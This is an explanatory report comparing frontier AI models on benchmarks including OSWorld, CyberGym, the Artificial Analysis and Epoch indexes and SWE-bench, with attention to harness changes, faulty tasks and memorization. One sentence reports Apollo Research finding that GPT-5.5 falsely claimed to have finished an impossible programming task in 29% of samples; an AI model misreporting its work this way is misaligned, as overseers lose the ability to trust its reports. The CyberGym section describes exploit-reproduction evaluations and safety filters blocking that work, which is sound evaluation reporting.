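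This could affect the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was stronger at the command line, so it may have gained more from tasks that allow shortcuts. If so, Opus 4.7 would be slightly better at the clicking itself. Only results for each task could confirm this, and neither company's launch page includes them.

Many tasks also require the model to guess what the user means. One instruction is to align the first text box on a slide to the right. That could mean moving the box or the text inside it, so a model that can do both may still fail by choosing the wrong one. On two of the slides involved, several boxes are also grouped together. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was too ambiguous to be fair.

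Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found serious errors in 36 of them, about 10%. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the script also requires noon pickup and return, which the user never mentioned. In another, the answer key has the wrong result for a calculation. Opus 4.7 failed about 79 tasks, so faulty ones could account for nearly half of its failures. They could also have decided the order of the top three models, which are within six tasks of each other.

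The test also changes over time. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab reworded roughly another 10% of the instructions between the Verified release and Epoch AI's review. Two laboratories that ran the benchmark a few weeks apart may have given their models slightly different tasks.

### The scores since April

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in a verified run and Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4%, both without a separate way to run code. The highest verified score was 90.2%, from an agent that could run code, built by the company Intelligence Indeed. If 10% of the tasks are still faulty, a model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 90%, so there is little left for this benchmark to measure.

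XLANG Lab released a harder successor in June. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with under two minutes in the original. The new scripts check many intermediate results, so a model can earn partial credit for an unfinished task.

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 earned 46.7% of the available credit and Opus 4.7 earned 20.3%. The gap is at least four times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. But GPT-5.5 had a "batch tool" and Opus 4.7 had the standard one. If the batch tool let GPT-5.5 perform several actions in one step, it could do much more work before reaching the limit. GPT-5.5 may well be better at long computer tasks, but a fair comparison would need both models to use the same tool.

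## CyberGym: reproducing known software vulnerabilities

CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw in a program, given a written description of the flaw. Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6 on this test, although it was clearly better at programming and at answering expert questions. Anthropic experimented with limiting this kind of skill during training, and released the model with filters that block most of the work the benchmark involves.

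### From a description to a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, from 188 open-source projects whose developers had already fixed them. The flaws come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to programs and logs the inputs that cause failures.

For each task, the model gets the program's code from just before the repair and a short description of the flaw, usually with its type, cause and approximate location. It has to produce an input, such as a file, that triggers the flaw. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a running copy of the old program, where it can submit an input, see how the program responds and try again.

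The harness then runs the input on the old and repaired versions of the program. Both have built-in checks that crash the program when it mishandles memory. The model succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired version doesn't. If both crash, the input has probably triggered some other flaw, and the model gets no credit.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. The task was also hard for models in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 22.0% with thinking on and 7.7% with it off.

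The model is given a description of each flaw and roughly where it is, so a high score doesn't show that it can find unknown flaws. The benchmark also has a version without descriptions, but the laboratories' scores come from the version with them. Crashing a program falls far short of a working exploit, which makes the program do something the attacker wants. The tasks cover only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks that use badly protected websites or stolen passwords.

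Still, reproducing known flaws and finding new ones take overlapping skills. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the models in the original study accidentally triggered 10 that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues then had models search 431 projects without descriptions of flaws, and the models found 25 more.

### The scores

The scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 come from OpenAI's launch table, and Opus 4.6's comes from Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which gives one more digit than the 83% in the opening table. Neither company's launch table includes Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

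| Model | CyberGym (%) | Tasks solved, about | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1 | 1,252 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | 1,233 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 1,191 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8 | 1,112 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1 | 1,102 | 1.1 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about 20 tasks. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in three. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 8.7 points, or about 131 tasks. That is almost six times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The two Opus models differ by only about ten tasks, which Anthropic considers negligible.

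The companies used different settings, though. Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview at default effort with thinking off, but gave them a tool for reasoning between steps. Each model tried each task once. OpenAI ran its models at xhigh effort. In the 2025 tests, thinking nearly tripled GPT-5's score but helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, so it's hard to guess how much of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 comes from the extra reasoning.

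### Two scores that moved

On 7 April, in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a score of 67% for Opus 4.6, rounded from 66.6%. Nine days later it reported 73.8% for the same model. Anthropic says in a footnote that it changed its harness parameters "to better elicit cyber capability", but doesn't say which ones.

The change added 7.2 points, or about 109 tasks, to the score of Opus 4.7's predecessor, although the model itself was the same. That increase is more than twice GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 and more than five times Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 looks like an improvement only against its predecessor's old score, which it beats by 6.5 points, since it is 0.7 points below the new one.

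Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score, which made Opus 4.7 look worse by comparison. That would usually be a reason to trust the correction, but Anthropic also wanted to show that Opus 4.7 was no more dangerous than Opus 4.6, and the higher score supported that claim.

The correction also cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16.5 points to 9.3. It's unclear whether Mythos Preview ran with the new settings. In the Opus 4.7 system card, its score stayed at 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 65%, so either the new settings didn't help those two models or Anthropic kept their old results. If Anthropic kept the old results, the 83.1% may understate what Mythos Preview could do.

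GPT-5.4's score seems to have changed even more. A jcmunera blog post about the Opus 4.7 launch lists GPT-5.4 at 66.3%, next to Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All three probably come from Anthropic's launch table. A week later, OpenAI published 79.0% for the same model, which is 12.7 points, or about 190 tasks, higher.

Opus 4.7 is 6.8 points ahead of GPT-5.4 using Anthropic's figure of 66.3% for that model, but 5.9 points behind using OpenAI's. Neither company explains the difference on its launch page. Anthropic's stated policy was to use the best result its rivals had reported, so the 66.3% may be an older OpenAI result from before a change of harness or effort level, as with the old score for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's figure is better for comparison with GPT-5.5, since both appear in the same table.

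### The filters were off

Anthropic's filters for Opus 4.7 are classifiers, programs that sort exchanges into categories while the model works. They block requests that rarely have a legitimate purpose, such as writing a computer worm, and "high risk dual use" requests, which include writing exploits. They allow ordinary "dual use" requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which defenders do routinely. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for an exemption.

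The model's system card can mislead readers about whether these filters were on during the test. The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an outside translator's Chinese version, states that all tests include safeguards unless otherwise noted. The CyberGym section notes no exception, so a reader would assume that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% with the filters on.

The safeguards were off. In its system card for Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% without them and 7.1% with them. With the safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, Opus 4.7 would have solved about 107 of the tasks instead of 1,102. Looking for vulnerabilities is in the permitted category, but the filters evidently classify most attempts to trigger one as something riskier.

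The difference was even larger for Opus 4.8, which scored 78.8% without the filters and 1.0% with them. The more capable model was therefore less useful for this work unless the customer had an exemption.

OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5, adding stricter filters that it warned "some users may find annoying initially" and offering verified defenders a version with fewer limits. It hasn't published a CyberGym score with the filters on, so the 8.7-point gap is between the two models' capabilities, and the gap between the products most people could buy is unknown. This uncertainty doesn't apply to Mythos Preview's partners, because Anthropic monitored their use without blocking it.

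### Did the training reduce Opus 4.7's abilities?

The filters were off, so they weren't the reason Opus 4.7 failed to beat Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes this to the training experiment, which it meant to affect only the model's cyber abilities. It says it expected a result similar to Opus 4.6's.

The flat CyberGym score fits this explanation. Opus 4.7 gained 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, and a model that understands large codebases better should also be better at working out how an input reaches a flaw, so something may have canceled the expected gain on CyberGym.

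But new models don't improve at everything. Opus 4.7 also fell by more than four points on the web-search test BrowseComp, and Anthropic hadn't announced any attempt to weaken its searching. It gained only three or four tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is in some ways closer to this kind of work than SWE-bench Pro. Its CyberGym score might have stayed flat even without special training.

To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7's 73% with the score of a second copy, trained the same way but without the experiment. If that copy scored 80%, for example, the experiment lowered the score by about seven points. Anthropic's launch post doesn't include such a comparison. Even with one, the scores alone wouldn't show whether the model had lost a skill or had only become more likely to refuse to use it.

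Results on Anthropic's other security tests are mixed. The table below takes them from the Opus 4.7 system card. Cybench is a set of security puzzles. In the Firefox test, the model is given crashes that Opus 4.6 found in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into a working exploit. The test leaves out some of the browser's normal defenses.

| Test (scores in %) | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
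|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.8 | 73.1 | 83.1 |
| Cybench | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 22.8 | 45.2 | 84.0 |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8 | 1.2 | 72.4 |

Opus 4.7 got partial control of the Firefox engine about twice as often as Opus 4.6. In a later run, which Anthropic reported with Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 succeeded in only 35.2% of attempts, still well above Opus 4.6's rate. If the training did reduce the model's abilities, it didn't reduce all of them. Full exploits were too rare in both models to compare.

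The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite pattern when it ran a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a company's network. The model didn't finish the attack, and it completed fewer of the steps than Opus 4.6 had. On its best attempt, it did work that would take a human expert about five hours, while the whole attack would take an expert more than ten. The institute cautioned that the model might do better with more attempts or a larger token budget.

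There is a little evidence that the reduction worked, but none of it isolates the effect of the training. The filters had a far larger effect. Even if the training lowered Opus 4.7's score by ten points, which would account for the whole gap with Mythos Preview, the filters lowered it by another 66. The training may still be useful, because it would also limit someone who got around the filters.

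### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Judged by CyberGym alone, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview would look strange, because GPT-5.5 scored only 1.3 points lower and OpenAI sold it to the public two weeks later. Skeptics made this argument at the time and pointed out that no disaster had followed.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, mainly because the model found previously unknown flaws in real software with little human help and often turned them into working exploits. Anthropic also reported that the model had reached the top of nearly all the company's existing tests, so they could no longer show how much better it was.

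On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 72.4% of attempts, and both Opus models did so in about 1%. Some of this gap depends on which flaws were available, since almost every successful attempt relied on the same two. But Mythos Preview stayed well ahead when Anthropic removed those two. It could use four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

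In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend line to models' progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap a little, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

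Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked so similar. One is that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

The other is that benchmarks such as CyberGym had become too easy. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, which would limit scores to about 95%, and it suspects that the real limit is lower. If any crash counts, the best models can crash the old program in more than 95% of tasks. Many of their failures are therefore crashes from the wrong flaw, and Epoch AI thinks the instructions don't make it clear enough that only the described flaw counts. Among the top models, the benchmark may partly measure how a model reads its instructions, so a lead of 20 tasks means very little.

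Harder tests separate the models more clearly. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 are only ten points out of 100 apart on CyberGym. On ExploitBench, where models build exploits for 41 old flaws in a browser engine, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and Opus 4.7 averaged 3.66 in one of Anthropic's two setups.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern. Mythos Preview completed the simulated company attack in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, the April version also completed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while all the other models failed every time. Epoch AI doesn't name those models when describing this result, but it cites the institute's tests of the April version to explain why the comparison with GPT-5.5 changed. These simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. Similar ones described in the Mythos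 Preview system card had no active defenders and little monitoring.

### Finding flaws is harder to measure

Anthropic and Epoch AI agree that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting software flaws, but they disagree on whether it was also a leap in finding them, a skill CyberGym doesn't test.

In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities found at 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked was 142% above the 2025 average. In May, it was 262% above. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, although the model found no new kinds of flaws.

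But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they were searching much harder than before. With that much money, they might have found many of the same flaws using older models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools.

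Curl is a single, unusually well-tested project, so finding few flaws there is weak evidence about ordinary software. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms. That still saves a lot of work, since people have to check every report.

The best evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than the Opus models at finding flaws comes from a private test that Anthropic reported with Opus 4.8. The model gets a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns some credit for triggering any memory error, and more for exploiting one. Mythos Preview earned at least some credit on 76.7% of about 830 targets, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as roughly equal to Opus 4.8 on this test.

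The twofold difference in success rate when models get no description of the flaw is much larger than the gap on CyberGym, which gives them one. But outsiders can't rerun the test without descriptions, and Anthropic didn't include GPT-5.5 in it, so it doesn't show which company's model was better at finding flaws.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of this kind. It tests whether models can find a flaw, trigger it and then repair it. It contains 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, and several of CyberGym's creators worked on it.

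## Results from outside testers

Artificial Analysis runs the publicly available models itself under one set of rules, and Epoch AI puts scores from many tests on one scale. Neither sells any of the models. In Artificial Analysis's runs, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on nine of ten tests, including two on which Opus 4.7 leads in the laboratories' own figures.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

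In spring 2026 the Intelligence Index was a weighted average of ten tests, which OpenAI lists on its launch page. Three are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard. The other seven cover office work (GDPval-AA), customer service (τ²-Bench Telecom), scientific programming (SciCode), scientific reasoning (CritPt), following instructions (IFBench), long documents (AA-LCR) and factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience). VentureBeat reported that agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability each counted for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis had just replaced tests that the best models had nearly mastered, which lowered the top score from 73 to about 50.

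Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which now describes a later version, specifies the same prompts and grading for every model. Models get no worked examples, and only the first answer in each attempt counts. The rules don't equalize effort, though. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest effort settings, max and xhigh respectively.

Opus 4.7 scored 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.2 and GPT-5.4 56.8, according to Artificial Analysis's *Opus 4.7* (2026). The company gives each score a 95% margin of error of plus or minus one point and advised readers to treat the three models as tied. Six days later, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had scored 60. If the margins are right, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 is about four times the lead's standard error.

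The scores below come from *AI Model Comparison*, a web page whose figures match those Artificial Analysis published.

| Test (scores in %) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 91.4 | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.3 | 39.6 | 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 60.6 | 51.5 | 9.1 |
| SciCode | 56.1 | 54.5 | 1.6 |
| IFBench | 75.9 | 58.6 | 17.3 |
| AA-LCR | 74.3 | 70.3 | 4.0 |
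| τ²-Bench Telecom | 93.9 | 88.6 | 5.3 |

GPT-5.5 was also ahead on CritPt and GDPval-AA, so AA-Omniscience was the only test in the index that Opus 4.7 won. Opus 4.7 does better in the laboratories' figures. Chavez, in *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7*, counted ten tests with a published score for both models and found Opus 4.7 ahead on six. Most of those tests aren't in the index, including SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7's best result against GPT-5.5. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are in both lists, but Opus 4.7 leads on them only in the laboratories' figures.

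The reversal on Humanity's Last Exam is large. GPT-5.5 scored 2.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported without tools, and Opus 4.7 scored 7.3 points lower than Anthropic had reported. Chance is very unlikely to produce a swing of ten points on an exam this long. The index used text only, so Artificial Analysis probably skipped the 350 questions with pictures, but that doesn't explain the drop either. To score 39.6% on the other 2,150 questions and 46.9% overall, Opus 4.7 would have had to answer about 92% of the picture questions correctly. The prompt and the grader are likelier causes. (Artificial Analysis has also listed Opus 4.7 at 42.3%, perhaps after grading the exam again, which is still below GPT-5.5's 44.3%.)

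Identical test rules can suit one model better than another. On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5.5 was within 0.1 points of OpenAI's, but its score for Opus 4.7 was 2.8 points below Anthropic's. Opus 4.7's low IFBench score may help explain the gap, since a model that doesn't follow a required answer format can lose credit for a correct answer. Or Anthropic's own setup may get more out of Claude models.

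About half of GPT-5.5's lead in the total comes from Terminal-Bench Hard. *AI Model Comparison* also lists a Coding Index of 59.1 for GPT-5.5 and 52.5 for Opus 4.7, which is consistent with an average that gives Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode. If coding makes up a quarter of the total, Terminal-Bench Hard makes up a sixth, so GPT-5.5's 9.1-point lead on that test adds 1.5 points to its overall lead.

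That test seems small. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 57.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.8%. These two scores and the two in the table are whole multiples of 1/132, as they would be if each model tried 44 tasks three times. With 44 tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.5's lead would be more than ten points by the simple formula. The one-point margin of error on the total probably covers only the variation between runs of the same tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best of the public models under these rules, but its lead could have been much smaller or larger with different tasks.

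Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same total but different strengths. In GDPval-AA, models use a command line and a web browser to do tasks from 44 occupations. Their results are compared in pairs to produce Elo ratings, which predict how often one model's work will beat another's. GPT-5.5 is rated 1,785, Opus 4.7 1,753 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1,315. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.5 would win about 55% of comparisons with Opus 4.7 and 94% with Gemini. Gemini offset its lower rating with its results on other benchmarks. Before GPT-5.5 came out, it led on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, IFBench and AA-Omniscience.

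### Wrong answers given with confidence

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and models may decline to answer. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, the highest share of any model at the time. But its "hallucination rate" was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Opus 4.7.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* explains that the 86% rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partly right or refused to answer. Those questions made up 43% of the total, so GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 37% of all the questions (86% of 43%).

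The test also gives overall scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26 for Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score equals its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones (57 − 37 = 20). The same rule gives approximate shares for the other two.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39 |
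| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

When GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer, it was wrong about 39% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 4.7. That gap is real but much smaller than the one between 86% and 36%. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly but almost never declined to answer. Someone who checks every answer might prefer it, while someone who relies on unchecked answers would be better off with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered nearly as many questions correctly and made far fewer errors.

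Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor mainly by declining to answer more often. It attempted 70% of the questions, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6, and its hallucination rate fell from 61% to 36% with no change in accuracy.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also found false confidence in GPT-5.5 in a separate test. Given an impossible programming task, the model claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

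### What the runs cost

| Model and effort | Index | Cost of the run, about | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | $3,400 | 75 million |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | $1,200 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 57 | $4,800 | 102 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $900 | 57 million |

The first cost is calculated from Artificial Analysis's statement that GPT-5.5 at xhigh was 30% cheaper to run than Opus 4.7 at max. GPT-5.5's token count comes from The Decoder. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis had put the cost for Opus 4.7 at $4,406, so these figures are accurate only to within about 10%.

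Opus 4.7 cost about five times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same total score, partly because it was run at max effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did as well at xhigh effort with about half the tokens, so a customer could probably get close to 57 points for less. With reasoning off, Opus 4.7 cost about $1,000 and roughly matched GPT-5.5 at low effort, which cost $500.

Totals from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in June, and GPT-5.5's total fell from 60 to 55 although the model was the same. The current version has nine tests and no longer includes GPQA Diamond.

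### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index can compare models that have taken different tests, whereas Artificial Analysis has to give every model the same ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and its *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Their scores on B show which model is stronger, which helps to show how hard A and C are. With many models and overlapping tests, a computer can estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty together.

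Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to its expected score:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability (its index value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with *D* = 150 and *a* = 0.1, a model at 157 should score about 67% and a model at 160 about 73%. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics behind the index.

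Epoch AI rates Opus 4.7 at 157, GPT-5.4 at 160, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 both at 156. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. In another table, Epoch AI puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155.1, with a range of 152.5 to 163.0, which includes all four ratings.

A single rating also doesn't show how widely the models differ on individual tests. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.7 scored 52%. On the programming test MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 scored 43% and Gemini scored 9%. Mathematics contributed to GPT-5.4's higher rating. It solved 59% of the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, compared with 32% for Opus 4.7.

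The available rating for GPT-5.5 is for GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive variant. In late April, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported its score of 159 as a new record. GPT-5.4's score has since risen to 160, though the model hasn't changed, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in. The 159 is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro was weaker than GPT-5.4.

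At its release, Opus 4.7 ranked third of 176 models on Epoch AI's index. By mid-November 2026, it ranked 30th of 240, and the top score was 173.

### Two scores for Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI also runs some benchmarks itself. On SWE-bench Verified, the older set of 500 software repairs, it measured 83% for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic measured 87.6%, a difference of about 23 tasks.

| Model | Laboratories' figure (%) | Epoch AI (%) | Difference (points) |
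|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 83 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 76 | 4.6 |

In Epoch AI's setup, a model can't look up the original repair in the Git history. Lookups may have added a few tasks to the laboratories' scores, but the harness, the effort level or variation between runs probably explains more of the difference. Opus 4.6 searched the history more often than the other two models in the runs that Shi described, but it lost the least in Epoch AI's run. Gemini models hardly ever tried, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro lost as much as Opus 4.7. Bjarnason and colleagues found that variation between runs alone can amount to several points on this benchmark.

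Faulty tasks may also help explain the gap between Epoch AI's score and Anthropic's. Opus 4.7 solved about 415 tasks in Epoch AI's run, and OpenAI found no serious fault in 418, so the model could have reached that score without passing any faulty ones. To reach Anthropic's higher figure, it must have passed some. No model on Epoch AI's page scores above 83%, although Epoch AI may not have run the newest models on such an old benchmark.

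Opus 4.7 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by seven points in both columns. Its lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 6.8 points to four. Comparing scores across columns would be more misleading, because Epoch AI's 83% for Opus 4.7 is only 2.4 points above Google DeepMind's own figure for Gemini.

### Mythos Preview's lead in months

Mythos Preview is missing from most of these tables because outside testers couldn't buy access to it. A few organizations, such as the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft, tested its security skills. Nearly all its other scores come from Anthropic, which chose the tests. Anthropic publishes its own version of the Epoch index, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 159.2 on that version. But Anthropic's version uses different benchmarks and its scores run lower. It put Opus 4.6 at about 152.5 when Epoch AI had it at 155.2.

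*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, tries to work out how far ahead the model was from public scores alone. For the security tests, its author took the best earlier scores and fitted a straight line through their log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. Log-odds keep the trend from passing 100%. The lead is the time the trend would have needed to reach Mythos Preview's score:

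months ahead = (log-odds of the score − log-odds on the trend line at the announcement)/monthly rise of the trend line

The author also estimated the model's place on Epoch AI's scale, using that group's public code and the benchmarks that Anthropic had reported.

| Basis of the estimate | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests, combined | 0.75 | up to 2.6 |
| Epoch index, estimated at 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
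| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 1.2 | — |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 1.6 | — |
| Anthropic's index, converted to 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Epoch index with SWE-bench Pro added, 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 | — |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | — |

The author concludes that Mythos Preview was generally one to two months ahead. The ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified comes from dividing by a very small monthly rise in the trend. If a trend stands at 50%, a score of 57.4% is three months ahead when the trend's log-odds rise by 0.1 a month, but ten months ahead when they rise by only 0.03. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had hardly moved for nearly a year, so the author is right to set this result aside.

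On Anthropic's own chart, the model is five to seven months ahead of trend, but the trend line includes only Claude models. So Anthropic may have sped up or caught up with its rivals without moving far beyond the best public models. The blog post's trend is better for judging the whole field.

The three-month lead on SWE-bench Pro depends on how much Mythos Preview had memorized. Anthropic's auditor gave Mythos Preview's solutions a median memorization probability of about 42% (read from a chart), compared with 35% on SWE-bench Verified. Either many Pro solutions had leaked into the training data or the auditor's estimates are unreliable.

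The post also cites an objection by K. Matthew Dupree, who wrote a simulation to show that an unreliable detector can make memorized gains look genuine. In an invented example, an older model solves 50 of 100 tasks. A newer one is no better but has memorized 40 answers, so it solves those and half of the other 60, or 70 in all. A screen that catches eight of the 40 leaves 92 tasks, on which the newer model still leads by 67% to 50%. The screen has reduced the lead by less than three points, although all of it comes from memorization. The similarly small reduction from Anthropic's strict screen is therefore weaker evidence of genuine improvement than it seems. Anthropic would need to show how many memorized solutions its auditor misses.

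Memorization is still unlikely to explain all of Mythos Preview's lead, since the model also led clearly on Humanity's Last Exam. Later releases are also consistent with a lead of some months on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement and was still 8.6 points behind.

The estimate for security is the least reliable. No model had completed the Cooling Tower simulation at the time of the estimate, but the UK AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done so. Epoch AI's June review, which drew on those results and harder tests, put the lead in security at about seven months.

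Mythos Preview's lead also depends on the starting date. The author dates other models from their public release but Mythos Preview from its announcement on 7 April, and acknowledges that this favors Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, on 9 June. Counting from that date would eliminate a lead of one to two months.

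## Chatbot Arena in May 2026: which answers users preferred

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and the company Arena now runs it. In spring 2026, Opus 4.7 ranked above GPT-5.5 in its default rankings, although GPT-5.5 led on Artificial Analysis's composite index. The gaps between the top models were small, so the lower-rated model in a pair would be expected to win nearly half the votes.

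### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a user types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The user then votes for the better answer. The site has no answer key, so a wrong answer wins if the user likes it more.

Arena has hundreds of models, and many pairs are rarely compared directly. It ranks them using a Bradley-Terry model, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. This statistical model gives each language model one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Arena uses the strengths that best fit all the votes, and it reweights the votes because some models appear more often than others.

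The published ratings put these strengths on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is

expected win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model that leads another by 10 points should win about 51.4% of the votes between them, and a 50-point lead raises that to 57.1%. A model needs a lead of about 190 points to win three votes in four.

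The method can also estimate the gap between two models that users have never compared directly. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result corresponds to a gap of just over 70 points, so A should be 141 points above C and win 69% of the votes between them.

### The ratings in spring and summer

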